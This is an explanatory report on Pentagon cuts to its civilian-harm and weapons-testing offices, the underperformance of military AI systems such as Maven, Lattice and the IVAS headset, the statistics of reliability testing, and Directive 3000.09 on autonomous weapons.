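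The evaluators recommended that policy officials write a plan for complying with both laws, and that the Joint Staff give the commands sample guidance and training materials based on past mistakes. Colby refused to write the plan, though he promised reviews of the Center and the policy. The Joint Staff replied that it already shared such material and could not safely speed up the process. The evaluators listed both recommendations as unresolved and asked for better answers by 12 June.

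### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's objection is partly about military culture. He has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict troops too much, and he has promised an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". Current and former officials said he considered the focus on civilians "woke", according to a ProPublica report carried by Defense One. But the civilian-harm staff did not write the rules of engagement and could not veto a strike.

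The Army claims that the new program is redundant. The laws of war already require US forces to take precautions to protect civilians, and Central Command had its own casualty policy in 2016. A 2021 inspector general's review found that the command was following its procedures for planning strikes. But it also found that the command's records of casualty reports might contain errors and omissions, and that the command couldn't show that its subordinate units had followed policy. The new program was meant to fix these problems.

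Driscoll said at the May hearing that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reported. He suggested that reorganization, rather than an effort to scrap the program, had caused some of the disruption. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the Army's own February 2025 proposal. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, said that final decisions were pending and that the department would meet "all relevant statutory requirements".

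Many officers have disagreed with the cuts on military grounds. Joint Staff and command officials told the evaluators that losing the program would make failed strikes, wasted munitions and damaged alliances more likely. Central Command had earlier argued that the work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal".

The number of civilians the program would have saved is harder to estimate. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said it would almost certainly have reduced the previous year's harm. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, excluding deaths from its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Most of those deaths came from two strikes in Yemen that spring, so preventing either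 strike could have lowered the total substantially.

But Hegseth had also let commanders approve strikes without higher authorization, and the effects of the two changes are difficult to separate. In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for judging the plan's effect. These could have provided better evidence, but the Pentagon, then under Austin, declined to set them.

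### The charge of a whitewash

Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, called the evaluation "completely whitewashed of the truth" in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). He said that officials targeted the program for immediate shutdown, that it lost 90 percent of its posts, and that the Center became "a shell on paper" with no budget, authority or view of current operations.

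Bryant has a personal stake, having lost his job after blowing the whistle on the cuts, but other sources support much of this account. The proposals to close the Center are on record, and two current defense officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff cannot investigate major casualty incidents. The evaluation states blandly that the Center "lost large numbers of personnel and leaders," without specifying how many or who removed them.

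"Whitewash" is still too strong a word for the evaluation, because the evaluators published the proposals, recorded that every objective had stalled, and rejected the Pentagon's reading of the law. They would have told readers more if they had counted how many staff had left and asked whether those remaining could do their jobs.

### A partial revival without a signature

In April 2026 Colby sent Hegseth a proposal to rebuild the program with 70 full-time staff. Every regional command would get specialists again, and the Center would move from the Army, which had tried to close it, to the Joint Staff. The commanders Hegseth had polled supported the idea.

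Colby described 70 people as 35 percent of the original program, which matches the mildest cut in Hegseth's poll. If Hegseth agrees, the commanders will get roughly what nine of them chose in early 2025. Meanwhile, the US military has fought in Yemen and Iran with almost none of these staff.

Fadel and Bowman reported that Hegseth had not signed the proposal by 31 August. The Center still had nine people in July. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States stayed away from a NATO headquarters meeting of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded. Colby's review of the wider policy, including Instruction 3000.17, is due by 31 December.

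### The Center's AI assistant

While it was losing staff, the Center used Maven to develop a tool that gives commanders in the field a fuller picture of the civilians around them. One current defense official told The Intercept that the tool provided a "better layer of protection". The Center also gave its civilian-harm data to AskSage, the Army's AI platform, to create a prototype assistant that helps staff analyze the civilian surroundings of an operation.

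According to the Center's annual report, the assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in one Army training exercise. Several more Army units have asked to use it. The Intercept's account doesn't give the original time or the number of assessments, and it is unclear whether the 97 percent accounts for the time a person would need to check the results.

The figure does not measure accuracy. The Army could test accuracy by giving the assistant and a team of experienced analysts the same districts and counting how many clinics, schools and shelters each missed. An exercise also can't show how well the assistant would work with old or incomplete data from a real war. According to early accounts of the inquiry into the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the cause was outdated intelligence. A quicker summary of the same files would probably have repeated the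 mistake.

There is a good case for developing software to help specialists review targets. If Central Command's AI produced roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, as Kane and Chaudhry write, the command's one remaining specialist would have had about 86 seconds for each, working without a break. The original team of 16 could have divided the targets and spent about 23 minutes on each. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, but even a full staff would struggle to review new ones at that pace without software.

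## The cut to the weapons-testing office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered a deep cut to the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons. Two days later, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Civilian Protection Center.

### Why Congress created the office

During the Vietnam War, soldiers received inadequately tested M16 rifles that failed in combat. Later the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, failed its tests. In 1983 Congress created the testing office, known as DOT&E, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, recalled both scandals in an August letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, which examines how well a weapon destroys its targets and survives being hit. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the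 performance of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The president nominates the office's director and the Senate confirms the choice, as MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* explains. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, so the office's findings don't have to pass through the military service that wants the weapon. But the office is part of the Pentagon, and the secretary can cut its staff.

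The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own testers, who plan and run the tests. If the Air Force wants a new armed drone, the testing office decides whether to put the drone on its oversight list. Air Force testers then write a test plan, which the office approves or rejects. An ordinary unit flies some of the first drones off the production line, and the office judges whether the test was good enough and whether the drone is effective, reliable and able to survive. The office reports to the secretary and Congress before full production begins, but other officials decide whether to buy the drone. A separate Pentagon office oversees the engineering tests done during development.

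DOT&E approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies in the year to 30 September 2025 and rejected one of each, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office rarely rejects a plan or strategy outright, but it often attaches conditions, such as testing every intended capability or covering more of the places where troops will use the system.

The annual report also gives some idea of what the departed staff used to catch. From fiscal 2016 to 2024, the office rated only 89 of 167 systems operationally effective and 77 of 159 suitable, a judgment that covers reliability, safety and training. Testers found significant problems in about half the systems. Without the office, the services' own testers would still have found some of these faults, but they might have been under more pressure to play them down.

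### The memo of 27 May 2025

Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. Only one of the civilians could belong to the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career rank. Civilian staff beyond those 30 were to receive layoff notices within seven days. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in temporary charge, so an official from a service the office oversees managed the cuts.

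The usual figure for the office's previous staff, 94, comes from a defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025); the memo doesn't give one. That total included 82 civilians and so 12 military personnel. By these numbers, the office lost 52 civilian positions and gained three military ones, which cut its total staff by 52 percent.

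Hegseth also ended all contractor support within seven days, though after 60 days the office could ask for contractors again, subject to review by the deputy secretary. The main contractor, the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. When its work stopped, the office's staff lost access to those data for about two months, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June audit of the reorganization.

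### How many systems each person oversees

Toh and Ayoub say the office oversees 268 systems. That averages 2.9 systems per person with a staff of 94, and 6.0 with a staff of 45. The workload per person therefore appears to have doubled, but both the staff and the list of systems changed again within months.

| Measure | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff (defense official, then memo) | 94 | 45 | – |
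| Civilian positions (GAO's appendix) | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Of these, in the air, naval, land and space teams | 62 | 17 | 28 |

The last figure in the civilian row, 45, counts only civilians, while the memo's 45 included military personnel. If the office also had its 15 military personnel in January 2026, its total was about 60. The oversight list had shrunk from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, which gives 2.9 programs per person, the same as before the cut. The office had restored the ratio largely by overseeing fewer programs.

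Even this ratio makes the office look better staffed than it is, because it counts administrators and cyber specialists as well as the teams that follow particular weapons. Those teams had about 4.3 programs per civilian position before the cut and 6.2 in January 2026, an increase of roughly 45 percent. The land team shrank from 19 positions to five. The ratio also leaves out contractors and counts a helmet and a nuclear submarine as equal amounts of work.

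Estimates of the cut range from about half to three-quarters. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, before Hegseth reduced them to 30. GAO's appendix lists only 89, perhaps because it leaves out some units. Warren and Norcross's figure of 74 percent is reasonable for civilian positions, while Toh and Ayoub's "half" matches the defense official's count of the whole staff.

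### The reasons for the cut

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed weapons delivery. He promised savings of more than $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he made the broader case: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he wanted the Pentagon to accept more failed purchases so that troops wouldn't have to wait for equipment they needed.

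This argument has some merit because waiting is also dangerous. A drone that is good enough this year may save more lives than an excellent one in 2035. But an untested weapon can fail in combat, which is the operational risk that Hegseth wants to reduce.

The savings are hard to check. If they had come only from the 52 civilian jobs, each job would have cost nearly $5.8 million a year. Most of the money must have come from contractors and other activities, some of which the office may need to pay for again. In August 2026, Warren and Norcross were still asking who had calculated the savings and requesting any analysis behind the cut. A year earlier, the Pentagon had told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

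Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging" and warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee critical programs. A former Trump official also doubted that so few people could do everything the law requires. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times it was "suspicious" that the cut came before a huge spending request, and said Golden Dome in particular needed scrutiny. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and Golden Dome was still on the oversight list that September.

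### Whether testing causes delay

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published in December 2025, is useful for checking both sides' claims. The audit, which began in August 2023, did not evaluate Hegseth's cut, but it examined how testing affects the speed of weapons programs.

The 79 major Pentagon programs that GAO reviewed in 2025 expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from ten years for a similar group in 2019. GAO attributes the delays to officials who start with unrealistic plans and assume that the weapon will do well in its tests. When it doesn't, costs rise and schedules slip, and program managers often blame the problems found in testing. GAO compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine", which implies that removing testers would hide the problems until later.

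But the auditors also found that testing often comes too late to help designers, and that Pentagon policies for the largest categories of spending mostly do not require programs to involve testers early, test repeatedly or get regular feedback from users. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that program managers traditionally did not see test findings until someone had signed the final report. Sharing findings earlier would save time without weakening the tests.

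Hegseth's complaint about duplication has less support. Responsibility is divided among several organizations, which can make coordination difficult, but running a test is a different job from judging it independently. The memo did not identify which functions were redundant.

GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO's advice to involve testers earlier would take more of their time, so the staff cut makes it harder to follow. Restoring the old office, which is all some critics want, would still leave much of the delay in place. In November 2025, after GAO had sent the Pentagon its draft, Hegseth ordered a further reduction in test oversight as part of a wider overhaul of weapons buying. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had not carried out any of the recommendations by August 2026.

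### What has happened since

Staffing partly recovered, but more in some subjects than in others. By January 2026 the cyber team had nine of its original ten civilian positions, and the space team had nine of 14. The reorganization eliminated a directorate responsible for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times, even though the military wants to be "AI-first".

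Staff who follow individual programs told GAO's auditors that they had more work, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They named electronic warfare as a particular gap and said they had too little secure space for classified work. The position counts support their main complaint, the heavier workload, though these employees have an interest in a larger office. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

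Some of the programs that left the oversight list had finished testing, and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others. In some cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. So the drop of 92 programs doesn't mean that 92 weapons went untested. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, the July 2025 list kept several prominent programs, including the Army's new rifle, under live-fire review only.

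The removal of a chemical weapons detector from the office's oversight in July 2025 is harder to explain. The stated reason was that the detector's development had stabilized. But according to the annual report, it had not completed the retests needed for an accurate evaluation, and officials planned to decide on full production in March 2026. The retests may well have gone ahead, but the office would not have independently judged the results.

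Small and fast-moving programs are especially exposed to the cut. The law explicitly requires the office to approve test plans for major weapons programs, but not for those in the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programs, but by February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110. Military Times blames the reorganization but gives no earlier number, so it is unclear how much of the gap is new. Hegseth's instruction to keep only functions required by law could still make the gap permanent.

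Congress has not reversed the cut. The 2026 NDAA, the yearly defense policy law, requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. Lawmakers also ordered a report on the effects of the reorganization, due within 60 days of the 2026 funding law, but the office had not delivered it by May. In June the office was still analyzing its workload and staffing.

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, Amy Henninger, by then the office's director, gave the order. The Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into a profile of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, but the reports had been public for years and anyone could have kept copies. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, found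 that on 17 August anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the same website. It republished them and argued that the removal appears to break laws requiring unclassified reports and public access to them.

### What the testers say about AI

The office was short of AI expertise before Hegseth arrived. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and skills for AI and other new technologies. The office had been finishing a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024.

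The latest annual report, published in March 2026, describes a similar shortage. To measure the performance and risks of AI, testers need people who understand software integration and data analysis. They also need realistic simulated ranges for autonomous systems, because live tests cannot cover every situation. In addition, they need good surveys of how tired or frustrated operators become when using complex software. The office plans to study the effects of recent cuts across the Pentagon's testing workforce, including gaps in expertise on emerging technology.

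The report's summary statistics show no collapse in testing, but most of the year they cover came before the cut. The office judged 16 of 26 tests fully adequate, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. Of the 28 system evaluations listed, 23 date from May 2025 or earlier, five from June and July, and none from August or September. The timing of tests could explain some of this drop, and the 2026 figures will be more informative.

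In the one documented lapse, from August 2025, the office could not observe a cybersecurity assessment of the Pentagon's Microsoft office software "due to staffing shortages". The assessment still took place, and the office planned to review the results.

No AI system is publicly known to have gone untested because of the cut, so the Brennan Center's warning on this point remains a prediction. GAO's auditors found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case. On 30 September 2025, the oversight list still included the Air Force's autonomous aircraft, the Army's AI headsets and Palantir's Titan system. It had no entry under the name Maven or Replicator, but that does not show that the cut removed them or that they went untested. Stronger evidence would be an AI system that left the list before its tests were finished, entered service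 and then failed in a way those tests should have caught.

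## AI systems that did worse than promised

Toh and Ayoub illustrate what weak testing could lead to with AI systems that have already disappointed the military. Their most striking numbers are for software that recognizes targets in images. These numbers are now old, since one set comes from a 2021 Air Force test and the other from a 2024 news report about Maven.

### Maven and the tanks

According to a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. The software's rate fell to 30 percent in falling snow.

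Toh and Ayoub do not say how many images the test used, or whether the soldiers also had to look through snow. People see less in a snowstorm too, so comparing the soldiers' 84 percent with the software's 30 percent may be unfair. The figures also measure only missed tanks, which endanger friendly troops, while the danger to civilians comes mainly from false alarms, such as a bus that the software labels as a tank.

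More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometer long after it reached Ukraine.

The algorithms did worse mostly because the scenery was unfamiliar. An algorithm is trained on labeled images, perhaps 10,000, and does best on similar scenes. Some models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Maven's team started with more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022 and kept only about two dozen for use in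 Ukraine.

Maven also detected people whom human analysts missed or were slow to notice. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Kraus describes a live raid in which an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Two anecdotes can't establish an accuracy rate, but they suggest that people and software make different mistakes, so soldiers using Maven might do better than soldiers or Maven alone.

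### The Air Force's overconfident algorithm

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program for recognizing missiles. The program had done well with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quoted Simpson as saying that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the new data.

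The 90 percent in that headline was the algorithm's confidence in its own answers, not a score from an earlier test, so accuracy did not necessarily fall from 90 percent to 25. Toh and Ayoub attribute the poor result to the new camera angle, but the number of missiles also changed. Simpson blamed the training data, and his account does not separate the effects of these two changes.

The false confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy. An operator who trusted the software would expect about ten mistakes in 100 answers but get 75. Sending only high-confidence targets to a commander might not help, because many of the wrong answers would also be rated high-confidence.

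More varied training data would help, but the military often can't get it. A driverless-car company can film pedestrians from any angle, but pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles are much scarcer, so developers increasingly use artificial images.

### What is public about newer systems

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2021, and Maven's current software is probably better than the version in the Bloomberg report. It is unclear how much better, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for it in 2025 or 2026. Kraus notes that Maven's budget is classified and the project has been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests for years.

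Officials have been more willing to talk about speed. One official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that large language models had made targeting five times as fast. If the military uses that speed to process five times as many targets at the same error rate, it will make five times as many mistakes.

In the summer of 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team tested AI planning software near Las Vegas, using it to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the program, called the test an "eye-opening experience" in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the AI produced battle plans faster than people did, but that some were wrong.

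### Drone boats dead in the water

In May 2025 the Navy was launching 30 drone boats when more than a dozen stopped. They were running Lattice, Anduril's software for coordinating uncrewed vehicles. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reprints part of the Wall Street Journal's account, in which the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The idle boats were in the way of other vessels, though stopping may be the safest response for a single boat that receives an order it can't follow. Crews were still towing the boats to shore at 9 a.m. the next day.

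The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and "misguidances" by Anduril. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software's configuration.

In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes the company as saying "we do fail … a lot". Anduril says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. It attributes the towing to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. It argues that large exercises are the right place for such faults to appear because they bring together systems built on different assumptions.

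Much of this is persuasive, because a company that never failed a test would probably be running easy ones. But Anduril calls the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, without giving the numbers needed to calculate a failure rate. The sailors also complained about what the company's representatives had told them, and the Navy can learn little from a failed test if it gets bad information about the system. Someone independent has to check the repair under realistic conditions, which is harder with a smaller testing office.

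Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, has blamed the bad press on older defense contractors, saying "they're gonna fight dirty" (Albergotti, 2025, *Anduril CEO*). The sharpest criticism of the boats came from sailors, though rivals may well have encouraged some of the stories.

Other companies had accidents that summer. Reuters obtained videos of a July test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies built the other. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

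A person with direct knowledge of both accidents told Reuters that the causes included human error and breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Two programs can each pass their own tests and still fail when they run together. Suppose one company's autonomy software sends a speed command every second, while another company's engine controller shuts down if it receives no command for half a second. Both programs work as designed, but the boat keeps stalling, and only a test of the whole boat would reveal why.

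After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. Neither side explained the pause to Reuters, so the pause does not show that L3Harris's software was at fault.

### The headset that soldiers didn't want

The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), is a much more expensive failure. Its display combined navigation aids with thermal and low-light images and was meant to show the view through a soldier's weapon sight.

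In a 2022 test, the testing office (DOT&E) found that an infantry company completed its missions more successfully with its ordinary equipment than with the IVAS 1.0 headset. Soldiers wearing the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them.

Many also felt ill. According to Federal Times' *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022), 80 percent of those who had discomfort noticed it in less than three hours. Representative Robert Wittman said at a 2023 hearing that a majority of those who wore the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. Nickolas Guertin, who then ran the testing office, did not call the device a failure, but he told the Army to improve it before issuing it more widely.

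The Army had been surveying soldiers about the headset, but the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that program officials had set no minimum level of user acceptance because Army policy did not require one. If 40 percent of soldiers had said they would wear the headset in combat, one official could have called that a promising start and another a reason to cancel. The auditors warned that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on a device soldiers didn't want. FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B* reported that the Army called the claim "inflammatory".

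The actual loss was much smaller. Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* puts total spending at about $1.8 billion. Nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage, though the Army may use some for testing. The program cost about $180,000 per headset, including development.

A later version, IVAS 1.2, had better low-light sensors and was more reliable, but an Army spokesperson said it was "unaffordable to produce at scale". The Army canceled that version's operational assessment in April 2025, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, and stopped production. Hegseth cut the testing office a month after the assessment was canceled, so that cut can't have caused the cancellation. Anduril is now developing a prototype of the replacement.

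IVAS is weak evidence about AI because the main complaints concerned the display, the sensors and the strain on soldiers' necks and eyes, which would have been problems in a headset with no AI. Carmen Malone, who audits weapons buying for the Pentagon's inspector general, told Congress in June 2026 that fast-moving requirements had led the program to adopt "immature technologies", and that redesigns, delays and higher costs followed.

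The program is better evidence of what operational testing can and can't do. Testers found that the old equipment worked better than the headsets, but the Army had already bought the first 10,000 by the time it decided not to issue them.

### How many successful trials are enough

In November 2025 the Army chose Lattice to control its defenses against drones. The software had succeeded in four out of four attempts in live-fire trials at Yuma, according to Free Press' *Anduril's Lattice is now the Army's drone-killing brain*. A system that worked only 70 percent of the time would have about a one in four chance of getting the same result.

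Testers can calculate how many successes they need. If a system works with probability R each time, its chance of passing n trials in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To be confident that the true reliability is at least R, testers want a system that falls short of R to have little chance of passing. For a confidence level C, they need Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. With no failures allowed, that gives:

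n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

For 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, the formula gives 21.9, so testers need 22 successes in a row. If one trial fails, they need 37 successes in 38 trials. For 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, they need 299 successes in a row. Lattice's four successes let testers be 90 percent confident only that it works at least 56 percent of the time.

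The formula doesn't determine what reliability the military should demand. The National Academies observe in a study of Air Force AI that users will judge a system against the performance they had before AI. For tank recognition, the Bloomberg report suggests a minimum of 84 percent, which is what soldiers scored. Software would need 14 correct identifications in a row to show, at 90 percent confidence, that it was at least that accurate.

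All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. If the software recognizes a tank in one frame of a video, it will probably recognize it in the next, so a 299-frame video of one tank is closer to one trial than 299. Similarly, if a dozen boats run the same software on the same calm morning, their success should count for little more than one boat's.

The trials must also match the conditions in which soldiers will use the system. The Air Force could have tested its missile recognizer on thousands of oblique images without learning how well it would work on overhead ones. The number of trials needed grows quickly as conditions are added. Day or night, clear air or snow, and jamming or no jamming make eight combinations, and showing 99 percent reliability in each at 95 percent confidence would take 2,392 trials.

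Software updates add to the testing needed, because earlier trials tested a different version. During a trial of its Altius drone, Anduril found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. It paused, fixed the fault and reported that "two days later, Altius flew successfully". One successful flight supports 90 percent confidence only that the drone will fly successfully at least 10 percent of the time.

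The calculation is even less dependable against an enemy. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through exercises that progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. Unlike most practice targets, a real opponent will look for weaknesses in the software, and a fault that appears once in 100 trials on a test range could appear in most engagements once the enemy learns how to cause it.

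Anduril says its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine against Russian jamming, which left many drones there with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. The company sent engineers to work alongside Ukrainian units and substantially redesigned Ghost. It says the new version, Ghost X, later met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests. Those results may not hold if the Russians change their jamming methods.

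## Directive 3000.09, the rule on autonomous weapons

When the Pentagon tests weapons under Directive 3000.09, it has to consider countermeasures such as the jamming seen in Ukraine. It first issued the directive in 2012, when no other country had published such a detailed policy, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It sets design and testing standards for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to approve some of the autonomous ones, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon.

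### One drone with two settings

A small armed drone might have a camera and software that recognizes air-defense launchers. On its "confirm" setting, the drone finds a launcher and sends a picture to an operator, who approves the strike. The drone then flies into the launcher, steering itself even if the enemy jams its radio link. Under the directive, the drone is semi-autonomous on this setting. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide the weapon in, as long as an operator decides which target to attack.

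To use the drone's "hunt" setting, the operator marks out a square five kilometers wide and tells the drone to destroy any launcher of a certain model that it finds there in the next half hour. Nobody approves the particular launcher before the drone strikes, so the drone is autonomous. Choosing a model of launcher or tank doesn't count as selecting a target, though choosing a particular formation of tanks would. Adding a stop button would make the drone "operator-supervised" but still autonomous, because it would strike if the operator did nothing.

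The boundary is less clear for homing missiles that find their targets after launch. Such a missile counts as semi-autonomous if troops use it in a way that maximizes the chance that it will detect only the targets they chose. The directive sets no minimum for that chance. A hunting drone confined to one field with one known launcher would work in much the same way.

None of these definitions depends on whether a weapon uses AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air defenses can already select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. Aegis and Patriot use conventional code whose behavior engineers can trace. The drone on its confirm setting might use much more advanced AI and still be only semi-autonomous. The group argues that machine-learning software fails less predictably than the older code,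 a difference the definitions don't capture. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system, so other rules cover software that only recommends targets. It also excludes cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said this was because other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

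### How senior review works

A drone with only the confirm setting doesn't need senior review, but one with the hunt setting generally does, even if it also has the confirm setting or the hunt setting was added later. A drone approved for open desert would need a new review before the Army used it in cities if the change took it substantially outside what officials had approved. The same applies to major changes in its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures.

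The organization developing the drone sends its request to the under secretary for policy. A working group with members from several offices, including the testing office, helps the senior officials consider it. All three officials at each stage must approve the request.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
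| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The controls, tactics and training demonstrably allow for it |
| Control of risks | The design respects the commander's limits on time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can quickly correct the software |
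| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

At both stages, the officials also check that any AI will be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles. Before fielding, they must verify that trained operators can understand the system and switch its functions on and off.

The directive defines fielding broadly, so even a prototype needs approval once a unit has it for operational use, though not for tests or exercises. Buying a drone through a faster route therefore doesn't exempt it from senior review, even though fast-moving programs often fall outside the testing office's oversight.

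### Exemptions and the waiver

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- operator-supervised weapons that strike materiel, meaning equipment, to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that strike materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a beam that disables electronics

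The exemption for base and ship defenses is easy to understand, because a crew facing 20 incoming missiles may not have time to approve each shot, and the missiles have nobody inside. The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles is looser because it doesn't require a sudden or mass attack, and it could cover many more weapons as the Pentagon's drone fleets grow. The directive also leaves the definition of "materiel" to a separate Pentagon dictionary and doesn't address whether a boat with a crew would qualify.

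Supervision is supposed to let an operator intervene before the weapon does unacceptable damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under time pressure. If so, the two exemptions for defensive weapons rely on a weak safeguard. But even this group would exclude time-critical defenses from the minimum decision time it wants Congress to require.

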